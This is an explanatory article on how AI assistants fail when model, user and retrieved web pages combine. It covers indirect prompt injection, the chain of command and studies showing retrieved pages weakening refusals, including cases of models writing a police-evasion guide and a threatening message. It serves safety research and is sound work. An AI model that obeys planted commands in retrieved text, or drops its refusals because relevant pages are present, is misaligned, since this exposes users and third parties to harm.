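# Safety failures that arise between an AI assistant, its users and the web content it retrieves

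## How an assistant builds an answer from a model, a user and the web

An AI assistant is a software product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and others are part of search engines, email programs and shops' help pages. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The assistant also includes hidden instructions, a way of fetching web pages, stored notes about the user, tools that act on other software, and filters on the output. An assistant can give a harmful answer even when its model passes its safety tests and the web page it draws on is harmless, because the harm depends on how the model, user and page combine. Understanding how this happens requires knowing which text enters the model, in what order, and who wrote it.

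By itself, the model turns input text into output text. Software cuts the input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model keeps what it learned in training but carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so anything specific to the user or question has to be in the input, which is called the context.

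Two kinds of company stand behind the product. The developer trains the model; the deployer builds it into a product and offers it to users. One company may do both. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the business customers who build on its models, and those customers are deployers in the sense used here.)

### One question about a mushroom

Suppose a hiker finds an orange mushroom and then comes across a blog post about chanterelles, which are edible but have poisonous lookalikes. She pastes the link into a hiking app's assistant and asks, "Is this mushroom edible?" The app's maker rents the assistant's model from a larger AI company.

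Before she types anything, the context already contains a system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words. Here the deployer, the firm behind the app, wrote it and told the assistant to be friendly, keep answers short and search the web for questions about plants and fungi. The developer may add its own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows for system messages from OpenAI that its business customers may not know exist. Users may be unaware of both sets of instructions.

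The hiker controls the user message, though she need not have written all of it. If she had pasted the text of the blog post instead of the link, the blogger's words would have been part of her message. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, point out that a chat window may record which text a user pasted, while the model usually receives the whole message as one block. Some products now pass this record to the model. For example, in the code editor VS Code, the chat box of the programming assistant Claude Code marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Dictated messages and messages from another program have no paste record.

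To read the blog post, the model needs a tool, which is a function it can call, such as web search, email or running code. Instructions in the context list the available tools and the syntax for each. The model calls a tool by writing a short piece of text in that syntax. The app's software then runs the function, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs a signal that its turn is over. In the hiker's case, one call fetches the linked page, and a second might search the web for a phrase such as "chanterelle poisonous lookalikes". The model composes that query from the hiker's question, the deployer's instructions and whatever the blog post contained, so all three influence what the assistant looks for.

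*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides this work into four stages: formulating a query, retrieving documents, adding them to the context and generating the response. A pasted link bypasses the query and the search ranking because the user has already picked the source. The same is true of an email attachment or a company assistant that works from a fixed set of manuals.

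A web search matches far more pages than fit in the model's context, so a retriever scores them and keeps the top few. A simple retriever such as BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning. Web search engines add many other signals. The search company controls the formula, and website owners work hard to raise their pages' rank. A high score means that a page fits the query, but the page may still be wrong about mushrooms.

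A fetched page often contains text from people other than its author. Readers leave comments, advertisers buy space, and anyone with access to the site can change the text after the hiker last looked at it. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker altering a company's internal wiki. An employee who tells the assistant to follow the wiki is then vouching for instructions she has never seen. On the mushroom blog, a stranger's comment ("we eat these every autumn") may enter the context next to the blogger's careful description. Some strangers also use a technique called indirect prompt injection, in which they plant commands in pages, hoping a model will carry them out.

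An assistant with memory saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later contexts, such as that the user is vegetarian, forages at weekends and dislikes long answers. The hiker supplied those facts, but the model often chose the wording. The model's own text plays a larger part in agents, which are assistants that take actions through tools over several steps. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studies long-running agents that replace most of their history with a summary the model wrote, then start the next run from that summary. Other products cut text instead. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. OpenAI added guidance on memory in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes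 a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

The model then generates the answer. The developer influences this step through training, which ended before the hiker went for her walk. The answer can draw on both the pages in the context and what the model learned in training, and a reader cannot always tell from the wording which source a sentence came from.

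The assistant may take an action as well as answer. If the hiker adds "and save the spot", the model produces a call to the app's map tool with the coordinates and perhaps the label "edible chanterelles", and the software executes it. The label stays on the map after the conversation ends, and anyone with access to the map can see it. Other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are harder to undo.

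The last step is the output filter, often a separate, smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Researchers use Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for example. The developer or the deployer chooses the filter and sets its categories. The filter checks for kinds of forbidden content but cannot check whether the hiker's mushroom is a chanterelle.

### The retrieval formula

Retrieval means fetching outside text and placing it in the model's input before it answers. Researchers also call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Deployers use it because a model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends, and because an answer that rests on a source is less likely to be invented and easier to check. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set the process out as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

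r = G(i, D, q)

Here G is the model, q is the user's question, and D is the set of documents, d₁ to dₖ, that the retriever ranked highest for q. The instruction i tells the model what to do with them, for instance "You should only use the following documents." The response is r. The commas stand for nothing more elaborate than joining: a template puts the instruction first, then the documents, then the question, and the result is one long text. Without retrieval the formula is shorter:

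r = G(i′, q)

G is the same trained model in both lines, but the documents and the instruction are new. The instruction i′ is a request for an answer, while i is a request for an answer built from supplied material. If an assistant with retrieval behaves differently from the bare model, the cause may be the pages, the request to work from them, or both. An and colleagues therefore tested two versions of i, one that confined the model to the documents and one that also allowed its own knowledge.

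In the hiker's case, q is her question, D holds the blog post and a few search results, and i is part of the system prompt. The formula covers a single run of the model, but a real assistant runs the model several times for one answer. An early run that writes a search query helps determine D for the next run. The input also includes memory and the earlier conversation.

### One stream of text

The model receives system instructions, the user's words, retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as a single sequence of tokens, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The application inserts role tags, which label stretches of text as system, user, assistant or tool. The tags also indicate rank. A system prompt outranks a user message, and the model should use tool output, including any web page, as information for its answer and not follow it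 as instructions.

OpenAI calls this ranking a "chain of command". Fixed rules from the Model Spec come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the business customer's instructions, the user's instructions, and a set of defaults that context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text rank below all of these and have no authority of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. People higher in the chain can give retrieved text some of their authority. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to respect the instructions in the project's README file, so a rule of ignoring every instruction in retrieved text would disrupt ordinary work.

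A model learns the chain of command in training, and no mechanism enforces it. Conventional secure software separates code from data, but a language model receives instructions and data as natural language in the same context. For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful but not a hard security boundary. They fall short partly because every token, whoever wrote it, passes through the same first layer, which converts tokens into numbers and, as *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) notes, gives no input more privilege than another. *LLMON* (2026) also points to ordinary fine-tuning, which uses a flat sequence of tokens, so a model may learn to follow instruction-like text anywhere in the context. To address these problems, *Multi-Stream LLMs* proposes separate parallel streams for different inputs,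 and *LLMON* proposes a markup language that labels spans as instruction or data.

A tag records only the channel through which text arrived, and this would be true even if the model followed tags perfectly. The same tool tag covers the blogger's description, the advertisement beside it and the stranger's comment underneath, just as the same user tag covers the hiker's question and anything she pasted above it. Within a channel, the model can infer who wrote what only from wording and layout.

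### How models learn to refuse, and how tests score them

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a question about mushrooms. Developers therefore train it further on examples chosen for safety. In supervised training, people collect harmful requests together with suitable replies, and training makes those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal can still offer some help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model withholds the steps for building a bomb but offers to describe how engineering projects run in general. The model's response is also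 meant to depend on how a request is framed. In the same document, the model refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tells a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although the two answers overlap. Most of the training examples pair a direct question with a reply. Nawal and colleagues observe that researchers designed these methods for models that generate text without outside information.

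The standard model-level safety test has the same form. It sends prompts to the model without retrieval, tools or real users, so it measures G(i′, q) in the notation above. Testers start from a fixed list of requests that the model should refuse. StrongREJECT, a list that Ye and colleagues use, has 313 requests; An and colleagues assembled 5,592 from nine datasets and sorted them into 16 risk categories. At that scale, a judge model usually labels the responses. An and colleagues use Llama Guard 2 to label each response safe or unsafe, and the tested model's score is the percentage of unsafe responses.

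A two-way label hides partial help, such as a reply that opens with a warning and then gives half the recipe. Nawal and colleagues instead have the model GPT-4o grade each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance with a harmful request. Two people regraded 400 of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as closely as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 between GPT-4o and the human grades and 0.79 between the two people. Some testers also give the grading model a rubric for each prompt. OpenAI's alignment blog shows one for a bot with orders to reply only in a single haiku. A user asks for three to choose from, and the rubric fails any reply that is not exactly one haiku.

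## What it means for a failure to come from the interaction

An interaction failure is a harmful output or action that depends on the combination of model, user input and outside content, and that nobody would predict from testing each of them alone. The second condition is necessary because almost every harm depends on several things at once. Even a page of bad advice harms nobody until somebody reads it. The term therefore covers only cases where separate checks found no problem: the model refused what it should refuse, the page would not mislead an ordinary reader, and the user asked a reasonable question.

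### Changing one element at a time

A tester can find out whether a harm came from the interaction by changing one element at a time and seeing whether the harm goes away. Suppose a hiking app tells a woman that she can eat an orange mushroom that is in fact poisonous. The tester reruns the exchange with a different web page, then with the original page and a plainer question, then with the original page and question but another model. If the wrong answer disappears each time, it depended on all three elements. The page contributed little if the app gives the same wrong answer whichever page it retrieves.

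Language models choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to repeat each arrangement many times and compare rates of harm. A reworded question may also bring back different pages, so the tester saves the original pages and feeds them in again.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agents, with no attacker involved, in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). They varied updates to an agent's memory, to its prompts and stored procedures, and to its tools, while keeping the model the same. For each pair of updates, they ran a task with neither, with each alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone made the agent less useful. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and another puts a new account into memory. Either update is harmless alone,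 but together they give Bob access to the new account.

On a set of banking tasks, 157 of 600 pairs passed that screen, and 22 of the 157 (14%) led to a safety violation once both updates were active. Two other benchmarks gave 2 failures in 11 pairs and 19 in 1,243. The last rate is much lower partly because that benchmark covered a far broader mix of pairs, while the banking set concentrated on tasks whose parts were likely to affect each other. The researchers then tested updates in groups of three, each of which takes eight arrangements, and found 18 failures in which each update alone and every pair had been safe. These percentages don't carry over to a search assistant, where the elements are questions and web pages. But the results show that the comparison is practical and that such failures occur without anyone trying to cause them.

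### Measuring the interaction

Epidemiologists use the same four-way comparison to study diseases with more than one cause. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write p₁₁ for the rate of harm with both factors present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the rates with one factor alone, and p₀₀ for the rate with neither. The interaction is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects, which simplifies to:

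interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

In an invented example, a health assistant gives harmful answers in 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rises to 0.2% if the user demands a one-word answer, or if the search returns a certain forum thread. When both happen, it is 8%. If the two effects only added up, the rate would be 0.3%, so the interaction accounts for the other 7.7 percentage points. A tester who varied one factor at a time would have seen the rate rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and would probably have approved the product.

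However, the measure depends on the scale. In a second invented example, the failure rate is 1% with neither factor, 4% with only the first, 5% with only the second and 20% with both. On a difference scale, the interaction is 20 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 12 percentage points. On a ratio scale, there is no interaction, because the first factor multiplies the baseline rate by four, the second multiplies it by five, and both together multiply it by twenty, which is four times five. A similar pattern appears in real data, such as VanderWeele and Knol's figures for lung cancer among people exposed to asbestos and tobacco smoke.

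| | Neither factor | One alone | Other alone | Both | Interaction, by differences | Interaction, by ratios (1 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented health assistant | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8% | 7.7 points | 20 |
| Second invented example | 1% | 4% | 5% | 20% | 12 points | 1 |
| Lung cancer: asbestos, smoking | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.95% | 4.50% | 2.99 points | 0.78 |

If both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so saying that they interact means little without naming the scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend always looking at differences, because these give the number of people affected. In the second example, adding the factor that produces a 5% rate on its own to 1,000 ordinary conversations results in 40 more harmful answers. Adding it to 1,000 conversations that already have the other factor results in 160 more. The rate rises fivefold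 in both cases, so a deployer deciding where to put a safeguard needs the differences.

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. One is that a factor has no effect in one setting and a clear effect in another, which VanderWeele and Knol call a pure interaction. They also show that if p₁₁ is larger than the other three rates added together, some cases of harm must need both factors. The second example meets this condition, because at most 1 + 4 + 5 = 10% of conversations could fail under at least one of the other three arrangements, while 20% fail with both factors present. At least 10% of conversations therefore fail only when both factors are present, even though the ratios show no interaction. This reasoning assumes that nothing else differs between the groups, which a tester can arrange by setting the factors deliberately.

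### Accidents without a broken part

The idea that a system can be dangerous even when its parts are sound is older than language models. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

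Perrow held that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow considered accidents in such systems rare but inevitable. By these criteria, an assistant with web search is interactively complex, since it can retrieve almost any page in response to almost any question. How tightly coupled it is depends on its use, because a person can check an answer after reading it, but an agent may act before anyone can check.

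Perrow's accidents begin with small failures, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, showed that an accident can happen without any component failing. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although the software and every other component had worked as specified.

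Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that arises when components interact in a particular environment. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve meets its specification, but nobody can tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable, but doing so sometimes prevents an accident. Like the valve's reliability, a model's score on a list of harmful prompts describes one component and can't show whether the whole system is safe.

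Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) do not share Perrow's fatalism. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they object that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which itself adds complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or limit the damage. Lifeboats, for example, limit the damage when a ship sinks, and designers can provide them without listing every possible cause of sinking.

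Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone may reach it together if the goal requires one capability from each. Spera grants that the mathematical point is not new. The proof rules out any general guarantee that combining safe parts produces a safe system, but it does not show how often such combinations are unsafe. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step with several simultaneous prerequisites. Such a failure could arise at any of these steps, but most of them may be harmless.

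The comparison with engineering is imperfect because nobody has specified what a language model should do with every page on the web. The reactor's computer had a written requirement for a gearbox alarm, so investigators could confirm that it had met the requirement. For a model, "worked as specified" means only "passed its tests", and a critic may reply that the model was faulty all along and the tests were poor.

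### Neighbouring failures and hard cases

Several better-known failures can look like interaction failures. In a hallucination, the model states something invented as fact. If it invents a mushroom species with no web page in its context, the fault is the model's, because there is no page to correct. In a direct jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's training to refuse. A tester can reproduce that with only the model and the prompt. A tester can also find a bug in one part, such as a fetching tool that cuts pages off halfway, by checking that part against its specification.

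The term "emergent misalignment" is easy to confuse with Leveson's emergent property, which belongs to the assembled system. Researchers use the term for cases where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. This misbehaviour comes from a change inside the model and can appear in answers to plain prompts with no retrieval.

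The boundaries are less clear when the page itself is bad. If a blog says that a poisonous mushroom is edible and the assistant repeats it, the page would have misled a human reader too, so testing the page alone would have revealed the danger. If the page is an obvious joke, the harm arises only when a model takes it literally. Indirect prompt injection falls between these cases, because whoever planted the command means harm, but the command does nothing until a model obeys it. It counts as an interaction failure because neither a check of the page's factual claims nor a list of harmful prompts would reveal it. A tester can predict the failure by feeding the model pages with planted commands, but this already tests the model and the page together.

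Facts about the user can also make the definition hard to apply. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless to most people but dangerous to some people who take insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, which tests without context leave out. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation workshop made a similar point about robots: water spilled in a laboratory matters less than water spilled in the home of someone who needs assistance. If a user told the assistant that she takes insulin and it still passed on a page's general advice to skip breakfast, the case fits the definition. If she never mentioned it, the fact that made the advice dangerous was not in her input, the page or the model, so swapping any of them for an equally ordinary alternative might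 leave the danger in place.

The test can also miss a real dependence on retrieved text. Suppose two pages carry the same misleading passage and either is enough to produce the harmful answer. Removing only one page won't change the answer, so a tester who tries each in turn might wrongly conclude that neither page contributed. Testers can address this by replacing the whole set of retrieved pages as well as single ones.

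### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, brought a version of Leveson's claim into the debate over language models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, are mainly concerned with misuse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a text does harm often depends on what surrounds it. A phishing email may read exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious part in the attachment or behind the link.
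2. The model does not see those surroundings, and a person who means harm can keep them out of the context.
3. Without them, the model cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look the same. It has to help with both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both costs too much. A model that refused to write emails would be useless for marketing, and one that refused every question useful to a bioterrorist would have to refuse bioengineering in general.
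5. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Much of the argument depends on the premise about what is lost by refusing, and that premise is stronger in some cases than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade, as many developers do. A rule inside the model can thus be sensible even when the model lacks the relevant information, provided that little is lost by refusing everyone. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so the argument's first premise does not hold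 for that material.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He argued that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the titles suggest, because he asks where one should intervene, while they ask where one can establish that something is safe. They say outright that training and testing models is useful. Training a model to refuse can prevent harm, as O'Keefe holds, without settling whether a product is safe, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that restricting a model enforces a boundary that its developer drew, which may reduce risk without showing that the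 deployed system is acceptably safe.

Their argument applies only partly to interaction failures, and they acknowledge that it is weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A phisher hides the malicious page from the model, but in many interaction failures the troublesome page is in the model's context, so the model could in principle have handled it properly.

### Would a better model solve it?

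One could object that every so-called interaction failure is a failure of the model, because the model reads the question and the page and writes the answer. On this view, there is a better reply available in any context, and a good enough model would always give it. It would ignore the planted command, recognise the joke, or ask for a photograph of the mushroom.

When the context contains everything needed for a safe answer, better training can make the failure rarer, and calling it an interaction failure does not excuse the model. Changing the model is one of the three changes in the test. But if "good enough" means giving the right reply in every context, then saying that a good enough model would have avoided the failure is true by definition and explains little. A good enough reactor computer would also have kept increasing the cooling water, but engineers learned more from asking why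 an instruction that seemed sensible for any fault was dangerous at that moment.

The context may also lack the answer. Two hikers may send the same words and the same link, one holding a chanterelle and the other a poisonous lookalike. No model, however capable, has a basis for treating them differently, because the text is the same in both cases. It can ask for more information or decline to identify the mushroom, and a better model probably would. The hiker with the edible mushroom then does not get a direct answer, and how often to accept that is a product decision. Information can also be missing because of how the software assembles the context. If it drops the early part of a long conversation, the model cannot take account of an allergy mentioned there.

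Even if a model could handle every context, its developer would still have to show that it does. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe this difficulty for a much simpler component, an electric car motor. One design may use a motor on each wheel, while another uses a single motor on the rear axle, and engineers who want to approve the motor separately must analyse every such use. They found this harder than analysing one actual car. The possibilities multiply faster for an agent. By the formula that Zhang and colleagues give, an agent with 100 possible states each for its memory, its prompts and its tools has 1,030,000 combinations that mix at least two of the three, not counting users or web pages. The combination in use can also change after testing. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, a deployer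 may rent a model without controlling when its developer updates it, so the combination that passed last month may no longer be the one in use.

Testers can check this objection by replaying the same questions and pages with successive models. If the objection is right, the interaction should shrink towards zero wherever the context contains the facts needed for a safe answer. Where the context lacks those facts, a better model can reduce the harm only by asking more questions or refusing more often, and testers should see it do the same with people who were never at risk.

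## How retrieved pages weaken refusals when nobody is attacking

A model that refuses a harmful request in a plain test may help with the same request once the software has placed a few web pages in its context. This can happen even when nobody has planted commands in the pages or disguised the request. In the experiments below, the user does ask for something harmful, such as help with fraud, cybercrime or weapons. The result still counts as an interaction failure if the model refuses the request without the pages and the pages contain nothing dangerous.

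### How far refusals fall

An and colleagues put their 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five passages from English Wikipedia. They used BM25 to select the five best matches for each question from about 20 million passages. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the passages. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and these answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all of them. The results were almost the same whether the prompt restricted a model to the passages or also let it use its own knowledge.

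These rates are approximate, including the 9.2% figure, because they rely on labels from Llama Guard 2, which matched a second judge model's labels 85% of the time. But Llama Guard 2 labelled both sets of answers, so its mistakes could explain the rise only if it wrongly flagged answers based on documents far more often than other answers.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that decide for themselves whether to search and what to search for. One agent read Wikipedia, and two others, built with different software, searched the open web. For comparison, the study also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, copies altered to remove the internal signal that leads to refusal. The table shows the percentage of requests refused on SafeArena, a list of harmful web tasks that includes misinformation, harassment and cybercrime.

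| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agents | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67%, 72% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62%, 61% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61%, 57% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57%, 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57%, 63% | not available |

Every agent refused less often than its model did without retrieval. One of Mistral's web agents had a refusal rate within a percentage point of the uncensored version's, while Qwen's agents refused far more often than uncensored Qwen. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models. Their main results support this for questions that invite stereotypes. On one list of such questions, Llama refused 80% without retrieval and 74% when uncensored, but only 45–50% as an agent. On the two lists of harmful requests,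 no agent in the main comparison refused less often than its uncensored version. A separate Llama agent with a dense retriever refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the uncensored model.

Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent's instructions to search and summarise may shift the model's attention from judging a request to completing it. Their results are for whole agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the retrieved pages. The drop in safety also seems confined to harmful requests. On 250 harmless prompts, a web agent's answers scored about as safe as those of the model alone.

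Researchers have offered four explanations for the weaker refusals. The page may contain the dangerous answer, so the model only has to repeat it. The page's subject may prompt the model to share knowledge it already has but normally withholds. Fetching a page for a harmful request may make the model more likely to comply with the request. Finally, any long input may weaken refusals because the model learned to refuse on short prompts.

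### When the page contains the answer

Dangerous pages are clearly part of the problem. An and colleagues had two models check each set of five passages, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They counted a set as unsafe if any passage contained an unsafe answer to the question. Only 5.3% of sets were unsafe, but with those sets Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time. With the other 94.7% it did so 7.9% of the time. Weighting each rate by how often that kind of set came up shows where the unsafe answers came from:

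safe passages: 94.7% × 7.9% ≈ 7.5% of all questions

unsafe passages: 5.3% × 31.5% ≈ 1.7% of all questions

share from safe passages: 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 1.7) ≈ 82%

An unsafe set of retrieved passages was about four times as likely as a safe set to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for about 82% of unsafe answers. Removing every dangerous passage would still have left Llama-3-8B giving unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% without retrieval.

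In one of these cases, which An and colleagues read, Llama-3-8B refused to help a user evade the police, then wrote a guide after receiving five harmless passages, including a history of car chases. Most of the guide's advice was not in any of the passages, but the model turned one passage, on how police use GPS trackers to follow a fleeing car, into a suggestion for getting away.

Wikipedia passages picked by a search engine vary in many ways at once, but in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled what the model received. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions, each under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, and articles on unrelated harmless subjects such as birds and climate change. Another model checked that the related articles did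 not contain the answer. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it.

All five models gave unsafe responses most often when the article contained the answer. The researchers also counted how often a response conveyed the correct harmful information, whether or not the judges flagged it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 6.4% without documents to 41.3% with the answer in the article, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 15.9% to 82.9%. Deployers therefore have good reason to worry about dangerous details in their document stores, even though such details explain few of the failures that An and colleagues found.

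### When the page is only about the same subject

Nawal and colleagues, in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, also tested pages that argue against the harmful act. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1, for a warning or counterargument, to 5, for content that directly provides what the request asks for. They then gave eight open models the request and told them to fetch the page and answer from it. The average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 across all the relevant pages. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

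Pages that warned against the act still raised the average by 0.45 points, to 2.25. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused to write a threatening message, but wrote one after reading a fire-safety page on how staff should respond to such threats. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox and describe the rise as 25%, though percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The 0.45-point figure may also be too high, because the confidence intervals for the same comparison centre on smaller rises, averaging about 0.26 points. The intervals lie wholly above zero for five of the eight models.

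Nawal and colleagues argue that a warning can make a model more willing to comply because the page's subject activates knowledge stored in the model. When they replaced the relevant pages with pages on other dangerous subjects (cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a software vulnerability), the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. So a page on a dangerous subject weakened refusals only when the subject matched the request.

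In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote the warning pages, replacing terms specific to the harmful subject with neutral ones while keeping the warnings. The researchers measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals. The probability was 83% without a page, 18% with the warning page, 65% with the rewritten page and 77% with an unrelated article fetched in the same way. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. Each model was tested on 50 requests for which a warning had already made the answer more harmful, so the figures help explain the effect but do not show how common it is. The measure is also crude, because its list of refusal words includes "I" and "As", which can begin a helpful answer.

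The wording of the harmful answers also suggests that the model drew on stored knowledge. When a warning page made Qwen's answer worse, about nine in ten of the answer's three-word sequences did not appear on the page. These answers usually resembled what the model wrote without a page after its tendency to refuse had been removed, though that comparison covered only 25 cases.

### Why the results on related pages differ

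*RAG-Safety-Bench* reports a less worrying result. Related articles that did not contain the answer clearly increased unsafe responses in only one of its five models, Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4's rate of unsafe responses rose slightly from a very low level. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave about as many unsafe responses as without documents, or fewer.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Three models appear in both studies, and their results agree. With the warning pages of Nawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more harmful, while the intervals for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B include zero change. Four of the eight models in that study belong to the Qwen family, and their harmfulness rose by an average of about 0.70 points with warning pages, compared with about 0.20 for the other four. A merely related page therefore does have an effect in some models,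 but the overall average gives too much weight to the Qwen family.

The rise that An and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B with safe passages is harder to reconcile with the flat result for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy may come from differences between the models or between the experiments.

| | Requests | Outside text | Who chose it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Harmful questions and writing tasks | Five Wikipedia passages | A search program | Share of unsafe answers |
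| Yu and colleagues | Harmful and biased prompts | Wikipedia or the open web | The agent | Refusal rate; scores from 1 to 5 |
| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful questions and writing tasks | One web page | The researchers | Score from 1 to 5 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Factual harmful questions | Usually one to three Wikipedia articles | The researchers | Share of unsafe answers, by majority of three judges |

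The kind of request probably matters most. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used questions whose answers appear in a particular Wikipedia article, and they left out requests to produce harmful text. Their prompt told the models to use only the documents. If a user asks for a specific technical detail that the article lacks, a model following that prompt can reply that the information is missing. Such replies became more common with related articles. A request for a misleading political speech doesn't depend on a single fact that the documents might lack. In one of An and colleagues' cases, Llama-3-8B received passages about the causes of climate change denial and reused them in a speech promoting denial.

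An and colleagues gave the same instruction to use only the documents, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference. Models also vary in how closely they follow it. When An and colleagues paired harmless questions with random passages, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, which it could do only from its own knowledge, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% correctly. But Llama-3-8B added its own advice to the guide on evading the police, so a model that keeps to its documents on harmless questions may not do so on harmful ones.

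### Fetching before refusing

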